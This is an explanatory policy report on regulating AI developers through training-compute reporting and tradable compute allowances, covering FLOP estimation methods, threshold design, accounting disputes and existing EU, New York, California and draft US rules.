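# Designing compute-reporting and compute-allowance schemes for AI developers

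## What compute reporting and compute allowances are

Compute reporting and compute allowances are two ways of regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power it uses. Under a reporting regime, developers (the companies that train AI models) or compute providers (the companies that own or rent out the data centres) must tell an authority about large training runs or large clusters of chips. Under an allowance regime, the authority sets a cap on total compute for a period and divides it into allowances. Each developer must hold enough allowances to cover the compute it uses, and may buy them from other developers or sell them.

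### Training runs and their compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, thousands of chips process a body of data and adjust the parameters step by step until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model, under a stated rule about which operations count. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which New York's new AI law starts to apply.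 In practice they would take longer, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

Compute is easier to count than data or algorithms, because chips are physical goods, while data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, and only a handful of companies design and make them. Much of the counting already happens, because cloud companies log and bill usage by the chip-hour. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, and a compute provider can check the figure afterwards without learning how the model works.

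Regulators want to know a model's training compute because of scaling laws. As developers put more compute into training, a model's error on its training task falls predictably, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler also link greater capability to greater risk. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures do more harm.

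Each of these links is loose. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think that training compute is a poor target for regulation altogether. They argue that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that much of what a system can do depends on that software and on the compute used to run it. They would regulate large developers as companies and leave individual models out of the definition of what is regulated.

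Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, so they want to use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would let compute alone trigger precautionary measures if the authority can lift them later. This defence works better for reporting than for allowances. When a reporting filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to file some paperwork. Proposals for allowances rely on the proxy more than Heim and Koessler do, because an allowance scheme rations compute itself and so restricts the wrong work wherever compute is a bad guide to risk.

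### Four instruments

Reporting and allowances belong to a family of four instruments, which differ in what they oblige a developer to do.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the authority sets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the authority about runs or clusters above a threshold | The threshold and the contents of the report | How much compute developers use |
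| Fixed limit | Keep its compute, or one use of it, under a ceiling | The ceiling for each developer | What the ceiling costs each developer |
| Tax | Pay for every unit it uses | The price of a unit | The total that developers use |
| Tradable allowances | Hand in an allowance for every unit it used in the compliance period | The total for all developers | The price, and who uses how much |

A reporting regime can operate on its own, but the other three schemes need one, because an authority cannot tax, limit or ration compute that it cannot count. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, extends the point to rules that are not about compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, because a company could always break the rule on chips that nobody is monitoring.

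The instruments also differ in how much measurement error is acceptable. An authority can still learn that a very large run is under way from a report that is off by 10%. Under a tax or an allowance regime, the same error changes how much developers pay, so they will argue over it.

### What the scheme is for, and what it should count

Governments might adopt any of these instruments for at least four reasons: to know what developers are building, to slow development, to get developers to spend more on safety, or to save energy. Each reason requires counting compute differently. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a mock disclosure that divides an AI company's compute by use. Its illustrative figures are 64% for research and development that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that detect misuse, and 4% for other research,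 with 7% idle.

**Government knowledge.** An authority that wants early notice of powerful models needs to know how many operations go into each one. These operations are only part of the 64%, because developers also run many experiments besides the big training run. Heim and colleagues call this purpose "visibility". It is the least demanding of the four purposes because a rough figure for a few large runs is enough.

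**Slower development.** To slow development, the authority would have to count the whole 64%. Lifland argues that if a rule delays only the training runs, researchers will keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, and the accumulated improvements will either produce a sudden jump when the runs resume or leak to rivals first. The limited evidence on how developers divide their compute supports him. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. Larsen and Dean accordingly count chip-hours by type of use, and would limit capabilities work to 15% of the total. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. A company under a limit would also have an incentive to label its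 experiments as something else.

**Safety spending.** A scheme for this purpose has to consider what developers do to make models safe, and it can bring that into a count of compute in two ways. It can require developers to spend a share of their compute on safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, asks for a quarter once models reach a certain score on a capability index. The company in the mock disclosure would fall well short, with at most 8%. A scheme can also make compute cheaper for careful developers, as Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes with allowances weighted by risk.

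If the goal is to lower energy use, the natural unit is electricity, and the 19% that serves customers matters as much as the research. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a trading scheme that covers only the electricity developers use for inference, which is the running of finished models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi deliberately exempt training because they fear that a blanket cap on compute for development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A scheme meant to slow development would restrict training instead.

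The purposes can conflict even when they rely on the same count. Bornstein and Bedi credit American export controls on chips with pushing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to find methods that matched leading models at a fraction of the training cost. That response helps a scheme meant to save energy but weakens one meant to slow development, because the chip shortage then causes less delay than the number of missing chips would suggest.

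### How trading works: two firms

Cap-and-trade is the usual name for a scheme with a fixed total and tradable allowances. Suppose developers A and B hold 50 allowances each, and one allowance covers one unit of compute. A has a promising model to finish and would pay up to 10 for one more unit. B's least useful project earns it only 4 per unit. If B sells A an allowance for 7, A gains 3 (10 − 7) and B gains 3 (7 − 4). Any price between 4 and 10 leaves both better off, and the price determines only how they split the joint gain of 6. After the sale, A holds 51 allowances and B holds 49, so the total is still 100.

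A keeps buying from B until a further unit is worth the same to both. Each unit sold is worth a little less to A than the last, because A has already done its most urgent work, and a little more to B, because selling it starts to cut into better projects. The authority doesn't need to know either developer's value for this to happen. It could in principle have given A the extra allowances at the start, but it would have needed to know the 10 and the 4, and a developer that expects more allowances for claiming a higher value will claim one.

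The sale itself does not reduce compute use. Any reduction comes from the cap, which holds only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. If the fine for using a unit not covered by an allowance were 3, A would exceed its allowance and pay the fine, since B will not sell below 4, and total use would rise to 101. The values of 10 and 4 measure only what a unit is worth to each company, so the sale would move compute to A even if A's project were the more dangerous one.

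Bornstein and Bedi put a single developer's side of this into algebra. In their model a developer that uses x FLOP a year has a remaining error of x^(−k), which shrinks as x grows (k is a positive constant), and pays a running cost of a per FLOP. It does best at

x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)).

When each FLOP also requires an allowance with a market price of b, the best choice becomes

x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

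which is smaller. With k = 1 and an allowance price three times the running cost, the developer halves its use. The number of allowances it received for free appears nowhere in the result. An allowance that it uses is one that it cannot sell, so using it costs b whether the developer bought it or was given it. The free allowances decide only how rich the developer is and whether it ends up buying or selling.

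Bornstein and Bedi derive this for inference, but the same algebra applies to training. Their claim that the scheme "provably" reduces compute is weaker than it sounds, because they assume an allowance price above zero rather than deriving it from the cap. If the cap is above what developers would have used anyway, allowances are worth nothing and use does not fall. They also assume that no developer is big enough to move the price by trading, which is a strong assumption for this industry.

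### How many developers train at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute available to five AI developers, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. On those medians, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a little over half of the five-company total, but the ranges are wide. Google DeepMind's runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

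The count of five includes only American developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the data do not yet include the leading Chinese laboratories, and that the choice of companies partly reflects how far the research has progressed. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to China's six leading AI firms, so simply adding the lists would give eleven worldwide. Epoch AI's estimates also cover all of a developer's compute, including what serves customers, so they show who is able to train at the frontier but not how much training each developer does. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in 2026, also arrives at five, because a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars and only five companies have been able to spend that much. The few companies capable of large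 training runs carry out only one or two a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Cost explains most of the concentration. Under scaling laws, the developer with the largest run has an advantage, but that run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips working together, and few companies have the revenue or investors to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so an authority can often check a developer's figures with the company that supplies its compute.

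Frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20% to 30% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that Google's and Meta's labs together used roughly 15%. A scheme that covered all AI chips would cover many businesses that train no frontier model, including companies that rent cloud computing and services that recommend videos or products.

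### The position in December 2026

Some governments require AI developers to report or register, but tradable allowances for training compute are still proposals, and no government is known to have adopted them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above a compute threshold. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a similar Illinois law starts at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. Compute determines which developers the New York law covers, but the filings listed in National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, concern safety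 frameworks, incidents and risk assessments, and do not include the running total of compute that an allowance scheme would need. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to get government permission to work on advanced AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. He describes a licence, not something that developers could trade. Christoph's plan is the closest to a tradable allowance for training compute, while Bornstein and Bedi's covers only inference. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, governments auction "permits for scarce automation capacity", as the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises it.

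## Counting training compute and setting a threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. New York's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did two measures that the Biden administration introduced and its successor dropped: a 2023 executive order on AI safety and a 2025 framework for exporting chips and models. To apply any of these rules, a developer has to estimate how many operations went into a model, because chips have no built-in counter that shows the total.

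### Two ways to estimate the count

One method starts from the design of the model. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute C is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

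where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters (200 billion) and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens (20 trillion) needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about that of an Nvidia H100), performs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. It reaches 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

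Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of the two methods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes without endorsing the authors' views. The parameter-based formula ignores some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP given by a more detailed calculation.

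The hardware method depends heavily on utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Without a record of it, an outsider could conclude only that the 35-day run took between 1.2 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the developer doesn't have to disclose the model's design or the size of its training data, which it may regard as trade secrets.

For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would make developers report both figures and would compare an average of the two with the threshold. (The body of their study uses the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean. For a gap of 1.4 it makes almost no difference.)

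The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are less demanding. A developer may use either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the 30% is measured against the true figure, a developer could estimate a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 0.98 × 10²⁵ and stay under the threshold. It can also choose whichever method gives the lower result.

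A 30% margin is tolerable for reporting. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so it grows by 30% in roughly ten weeks, and Heim and Koessler conclude from this pace that the exact counting method is not critical. The same margin would be far too wide for allowances, since it amounts to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run.

### Sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

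Many large models are mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N should include only the active parameters. If a model has 10¹² parameters, uses 2 × 10¹¹ of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the correct count is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the New York threshold. The hardware method needs no such correction, because idle parameters take up no chip time. A smaller correction applies when a developer keeps some parameters fixed while training the rest, because each fixed parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six.

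The hardware method can miscount operations if the assessor assumes the wrong numerical precision. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations per second. An H100-class chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers does about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. If the 20,000 chips had trained with 8-bit numbers, an assessor who used the 16-bit speed would count only about half of the operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally whatever its precision, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision.

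They depart from this rule for BitNet, an experimental model that stores its parameters in about one bit each. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which would shrink the count for the example model from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. However, they derive the 0.16 from the energy that each operation uses, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. A regulator that wants to count operations should reject this adjustment, because otherwise a developer could bring a frontier model under the threshold by changing its number format.

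### Which operations count

Training starts with pre-training, a long run on a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model further on selected examples, and in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. According to a recital in the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble), the compute count includes everything meant to make the model more capable before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by other models).

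Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that companies repeatedly fine-tune each other's models, so the total would have to be measured again each time. The second argument has weakened since they wrote. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most 14% except for one small robotics model. But DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. The problem of repeated measurement can be solved more simply, by exempting small modifications. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than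 ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Beyond fine-tuning, the main disagreement is over whether to count work that contributes to a model indirectly. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count all the compute the developer used to develop the final system.

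| Activity | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count, unless it serves only to reduce risks to society |
| Synthetic data | Leave out if it could also train other models | Count, unless it was already openly available |
| Distillation from a larger model | Count running the larger model, but not training it | Count both |
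| Abandoned runs | Leave out | Count |
| Running the finished model for customers | Leave out | Leave out |

In reinforcement learning, the count has to include more than the compute used to update the model. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. An assessor who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models trained with reinforcement learning also have to generate attempts before they can learn from them. The hardware method counts this compute automatically.

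Erben and colleagues concede that their rule on synthetic data conflicts with the recital. Their reasons for the rule are mostly practical. A developer may generate a hundred answers to keep one, may reuse the result for several models, or may buy it from a company that doesn't disclose its compute. They also don't want to treat developers that make their own data less favorably than those that buy it.

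In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Casper and colleagues regard it as the main loophole in narrow accounting. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from R1. V3's widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars leaves out R1's training. Casper and colleagues note that the Commission's draft guidelines also counted teacher models.

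The choice of what to count can change the total fourfold, as a hypothetical project shows. Suppose a developer spends 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 0.6 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 0.1 × 10²⁵ on running a teacher model that scores the student's answers during training. It had earlier used 6 × 10²⁵ to train the teacher, and it used 1 × 10²⁵ on other runs that it abandoned. Heim and Koessler would count 2.4 × 10²⁵, Erben and colleagues 3.1 × 10²⁵, and Casper and colleagues 1.01 × 10²⁶. Only the last figure exceeds New York's threshold. A legislator should therefore settle what to count before worrying about a margin of 30%.

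Casper and colleagues leave resources out of the compute count if they were already free for anyone to use, since their records are often poor and every developer has access to them anyway. A developer could game this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing from it with a count of zero, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

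They also exempt work that only reduces risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Erben and colleagues reject this exemption because safety work and capability work are often hard to separate, and safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. Erben and colleagues have the better case when developers must use allowances for compute, because the exemption would then be worth money and developers would have a strong incentive to label ordinary training as safety work. Developers can pay for safety work in other ways, and a regulator can reward it separately.

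Erben and colleagues also leave a loophole. When a developer builds a mixture of experts out of models it has already trained, they would count only the compute used to train the largest one, because they argue that the combination mostly reuses existing abilities. Ten models that took 10²⁵ FLOP each would therefore count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide compute this way and would revisit the rule if anyone did.

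### A threshold per model or a total per developer

Suppose a developer trains five models in a year, using 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP per model would cover none of them, but an annual threshold at the same level would cover the developer, because the five models together used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For reporting, a threshold per model is better than one on a developer's annual total, because five separate training runs don't produce what one run five times as large would. An annual total would show which companies use a lot of compute, but not which model deserves a closer look.

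An allowance regime needs each developer's annual total. If only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP required allowances, the developer with five models would need none, and others could avoid the scheme by splitting their work into runs just below the line. Splitting runs doesn't reduce an annual total. Using the total also removes many of the accounting disputes, because an abandoned run counts toward the developer's compute whichever model it was meant for. Abandoned runs have to be included, since most research compute goes to experiments and smaller runs. Teacher models need a different rule from the one that Casper and colleagues propose. If a teacher that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train has five students, counting that compute once per student would add 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the developer's total. The teacher should count only once, in the compliance period in which the developer trained it.

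The hardware method suits annual totals because it adds up chip time regardless of what each chip was doing. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues, explains that a customer's total compute use with a provider is an upper bound on any single job it ran there. If a developer used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a year with its only provider, no run in that year can have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. A reporting regime can therefore also use the annual figure to rule out developers.

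The chip total includes the compute that serves customers, which a scheme for training has to subtract. This is easy when training and serving run on separate machines but hard when they share them, because a chip's utilisation records cannot show which program used it. The authority also has to decide which companies count as one developer. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer so that the partners cannot split a project between them. Finally, a training run can span two compliance periods. About half of a 35-day run that starts in mid-December falls in the following year.

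### How fixed thresholds age

If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. A threshold that catches only the largest model when a legislature adopts it will therefore catch, 18 months later, every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. It will also reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. The amount of computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years.

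Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will pass each threshold. They assume that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year and that 40% of it (30% from 2027) goes to training models for release. They divide this compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

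| Year | Released by year's end, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Released by year's end, above 10²⁶ FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

At the end of 2024, Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the forecasting model gave 23. By April 2025 Epoch's count was about 30, with 2 models above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December 2025, above the median forecast but within the range. These counts come from the first months of a four-year forecast, so they do little to confirm it. Kumar and Manning also ran their model on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range.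 But they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so this was an easy test.

The forecasts may be too low, because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models. They may also overstate the European authority's workload, because some Chinese models will never be sold in Europe. Erben and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide for an authority to plan its staffing around.

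### Keeping a threshold up to date

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ FLOP for the European Union, so that the rules cover only the ten to twenty most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may adjust the threshold or add others by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so the change wouldn't need a new law. But a tenfold increase would delay the problem by only about two years. On Kumar and Manning's medians, about as many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028 (81) as exceed 10²⁵ at the end of 2026 (77).

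Reviews of the threshold need a schedule. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, and Casper and colleagues suggest one every three or six months. If reviews are six months apart, the threshold has to allow for the largest runs roughly doubling in between. Because training takes months and developers plan well ahead, Erben and colleagues also suggest that the authority publish the range in which it expects to set future thresholds. A review, unlike a formula, can weigh reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and a finding that the covered models are harmless is a reason to raise it.

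A relative threshold follows the frontier automatically. For example, it might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to catch about 15 new models a year throughout the forecast period, whereas the median forecasts for the fixed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold imply almost 50 new ones in 2028. A steady caseload is an advantage for an authority with a fixed staff.

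The drawback of a relative threshold is that a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. The rule stops covering a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP once somebody trains one with more than 2 × 10²⁶, although the first model is no safer than before. A leading developer could also time its announcements to move the threshold. The authority can remove most of this uncertainty by fixing the threshold at the start of each period, as Kumar and Manning suggest, but it still has to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. A relative threshold therefore works best once a reporting regime is in place. It makes sense if the aim is to monitor whichever models are the most advanced, but much less if danger begins at an absolute level of capability.

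Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate large developers as companies, and the forecasts add a practical reason to do so. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly, partly because the same few companies keep releasing new ones. A test of company size would instead cover a handful of developers, and their number should change slowly. It would also remove the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

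Size is a poor guide to who can train a powerful model, though. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Spending is also harder to define than operations, because someone has to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count, and a spending threshold needs regular adjustment as chips improve. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rules applying to any developer that exceeds either. A developer that saves compute by paying people to write its training data would still exceed the cost threshold.

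A reporting regime can combine these remedies by using a per-model threshold, reviewed twice a year, and a company test that keeps large developers covered whatever they call their models. An allowance regime can use the company test to decide who has to take part, but a company just below the cutoff would then need no allowances, while one just above it would need them for all its compute. The authority could reduce this jump by exempting the same first amount of compute for every developer.

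### Whether compute is still a useful indicator

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and capability is becoming unpredictable. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and much recent progress comes from better data and training methods.

Further training can improve a model's performance with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues describe experiments with a set of school mathematics problems on which a score of 80% used to require a model with about 34 billion parameters. Researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters further on purpose-made synthetic data, which raised its score from 45% to 68% for about 2% more compute. This result covers only one skill, as small models still seem unable to reason across many subjects. Large models can also improve this way. The Allen Institute for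 AI added a last training step to a model with 405 billion parameters, which raised its average score across many tests from 58.2 to 61.2. That step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the original training took roughly 80,000 times as much.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, like those other regulators use. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full risk assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration passes a set level. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

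A training-compute threshold can still identify most of the leading models as algorithms become more efficient. Efficiency gains arrive gradually, and a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will get a worse model if its algorithms stay the same. Developers have also tended to use the compute they save to train larger models, so the most capable models are still mostly those trained with the most compute, even though a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. These gains are a bigger problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, because it would have to fall as algorithms improve and would then cover more and more old models.

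Inference-time compute is a harder objection to answer because it also disturbs the ranking. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or write many answers and pick the best. This improves results without adding to training compute, so two models with the same count can differ widely in what they can do. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of thresholds for developers because it happens downstream, when people use the model. That is unconvincing, since developers themselves sell models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, an early example. But Erben and colleagues are right that inference compute belongs in the count when its results go back into training.

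The filter therefore needs a second route for models that it misses. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used, because some risks, such as bias, grow with the number of people affected. Designation works only if the authority finds out about the model without relying on the threshold, and it is least likely to know about a small developer with an unusually efficient method.

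Erben and colleagues also write that compute thresholds would become useless if developers stopped training new base models and kept improving old ones with additional training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while the compute count hardly changed. They saw no sign of this in 2025. An authority can watch for it by comparing test scores with reported compute at each review.

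## Writing the reporting duty

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed that companies report their large training runs and computing clusters to it every quarter. The rule never took effect, but it is still the most complete draft of a reporting duty based on compute. BIS had to make six choices that any drafter faces: who reports, what triggers a report, what the report contains, whether it is due before or after training, who may see it, and what the penalty is for not reporting.

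### The legal basis of the American draft

BIS could rely on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, the act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support national defense. The 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to use these powers on developers. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were developing or planning powerful models. The proposed rule would have replaced that single survey with a permanent reporting duty.

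This route is quick, but it ties every question to defense. BIS justified its questions about safety testing, for example, by arguing that the military would struggle to use products that behave unpredictably. The route also makes the duty easy to remove. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's tracker of AI rules, still listed the rule as a proposal that November, and two months later President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. New York put its duty into a statute, which takes longer to pass but stays in force when a new governor takes office.

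### What the existing laws require

The table compares the BIS draft with the notification duty in Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS draft (never in force) | A training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | A short notice, then answers about training, security and safety tests | Every quarter, looking six months ahead; answers within 30 days | BIS | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
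| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Two weeks after it does, or after the developer knows that it will | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of risk assessments | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every quarter | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
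| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every quarter; registration by 1 January 2027 | The public; DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

New York's law is so close to California's because New York amended it to match. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and model reports. The framework explains how a developer finds and limits catastrophic risks. The developer publishes the model report when it releases a new model, and the report covers details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, has similar requirements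 and adds independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers (2026). Its account of the Illinois law mentions no compute figure.

Of these laws, only the EU's clearly requires a compute figure. A developer has to send the Commission evidence that its model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and that evidence is an estimate of training compute. California and New York use compute only to decide which developers their laws cover. A developer has to know whether its training compute is above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it doesn't have to publish or file the number. National Law Review advises developers to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum, which would be very useful to an authority but stays in the developer's files.

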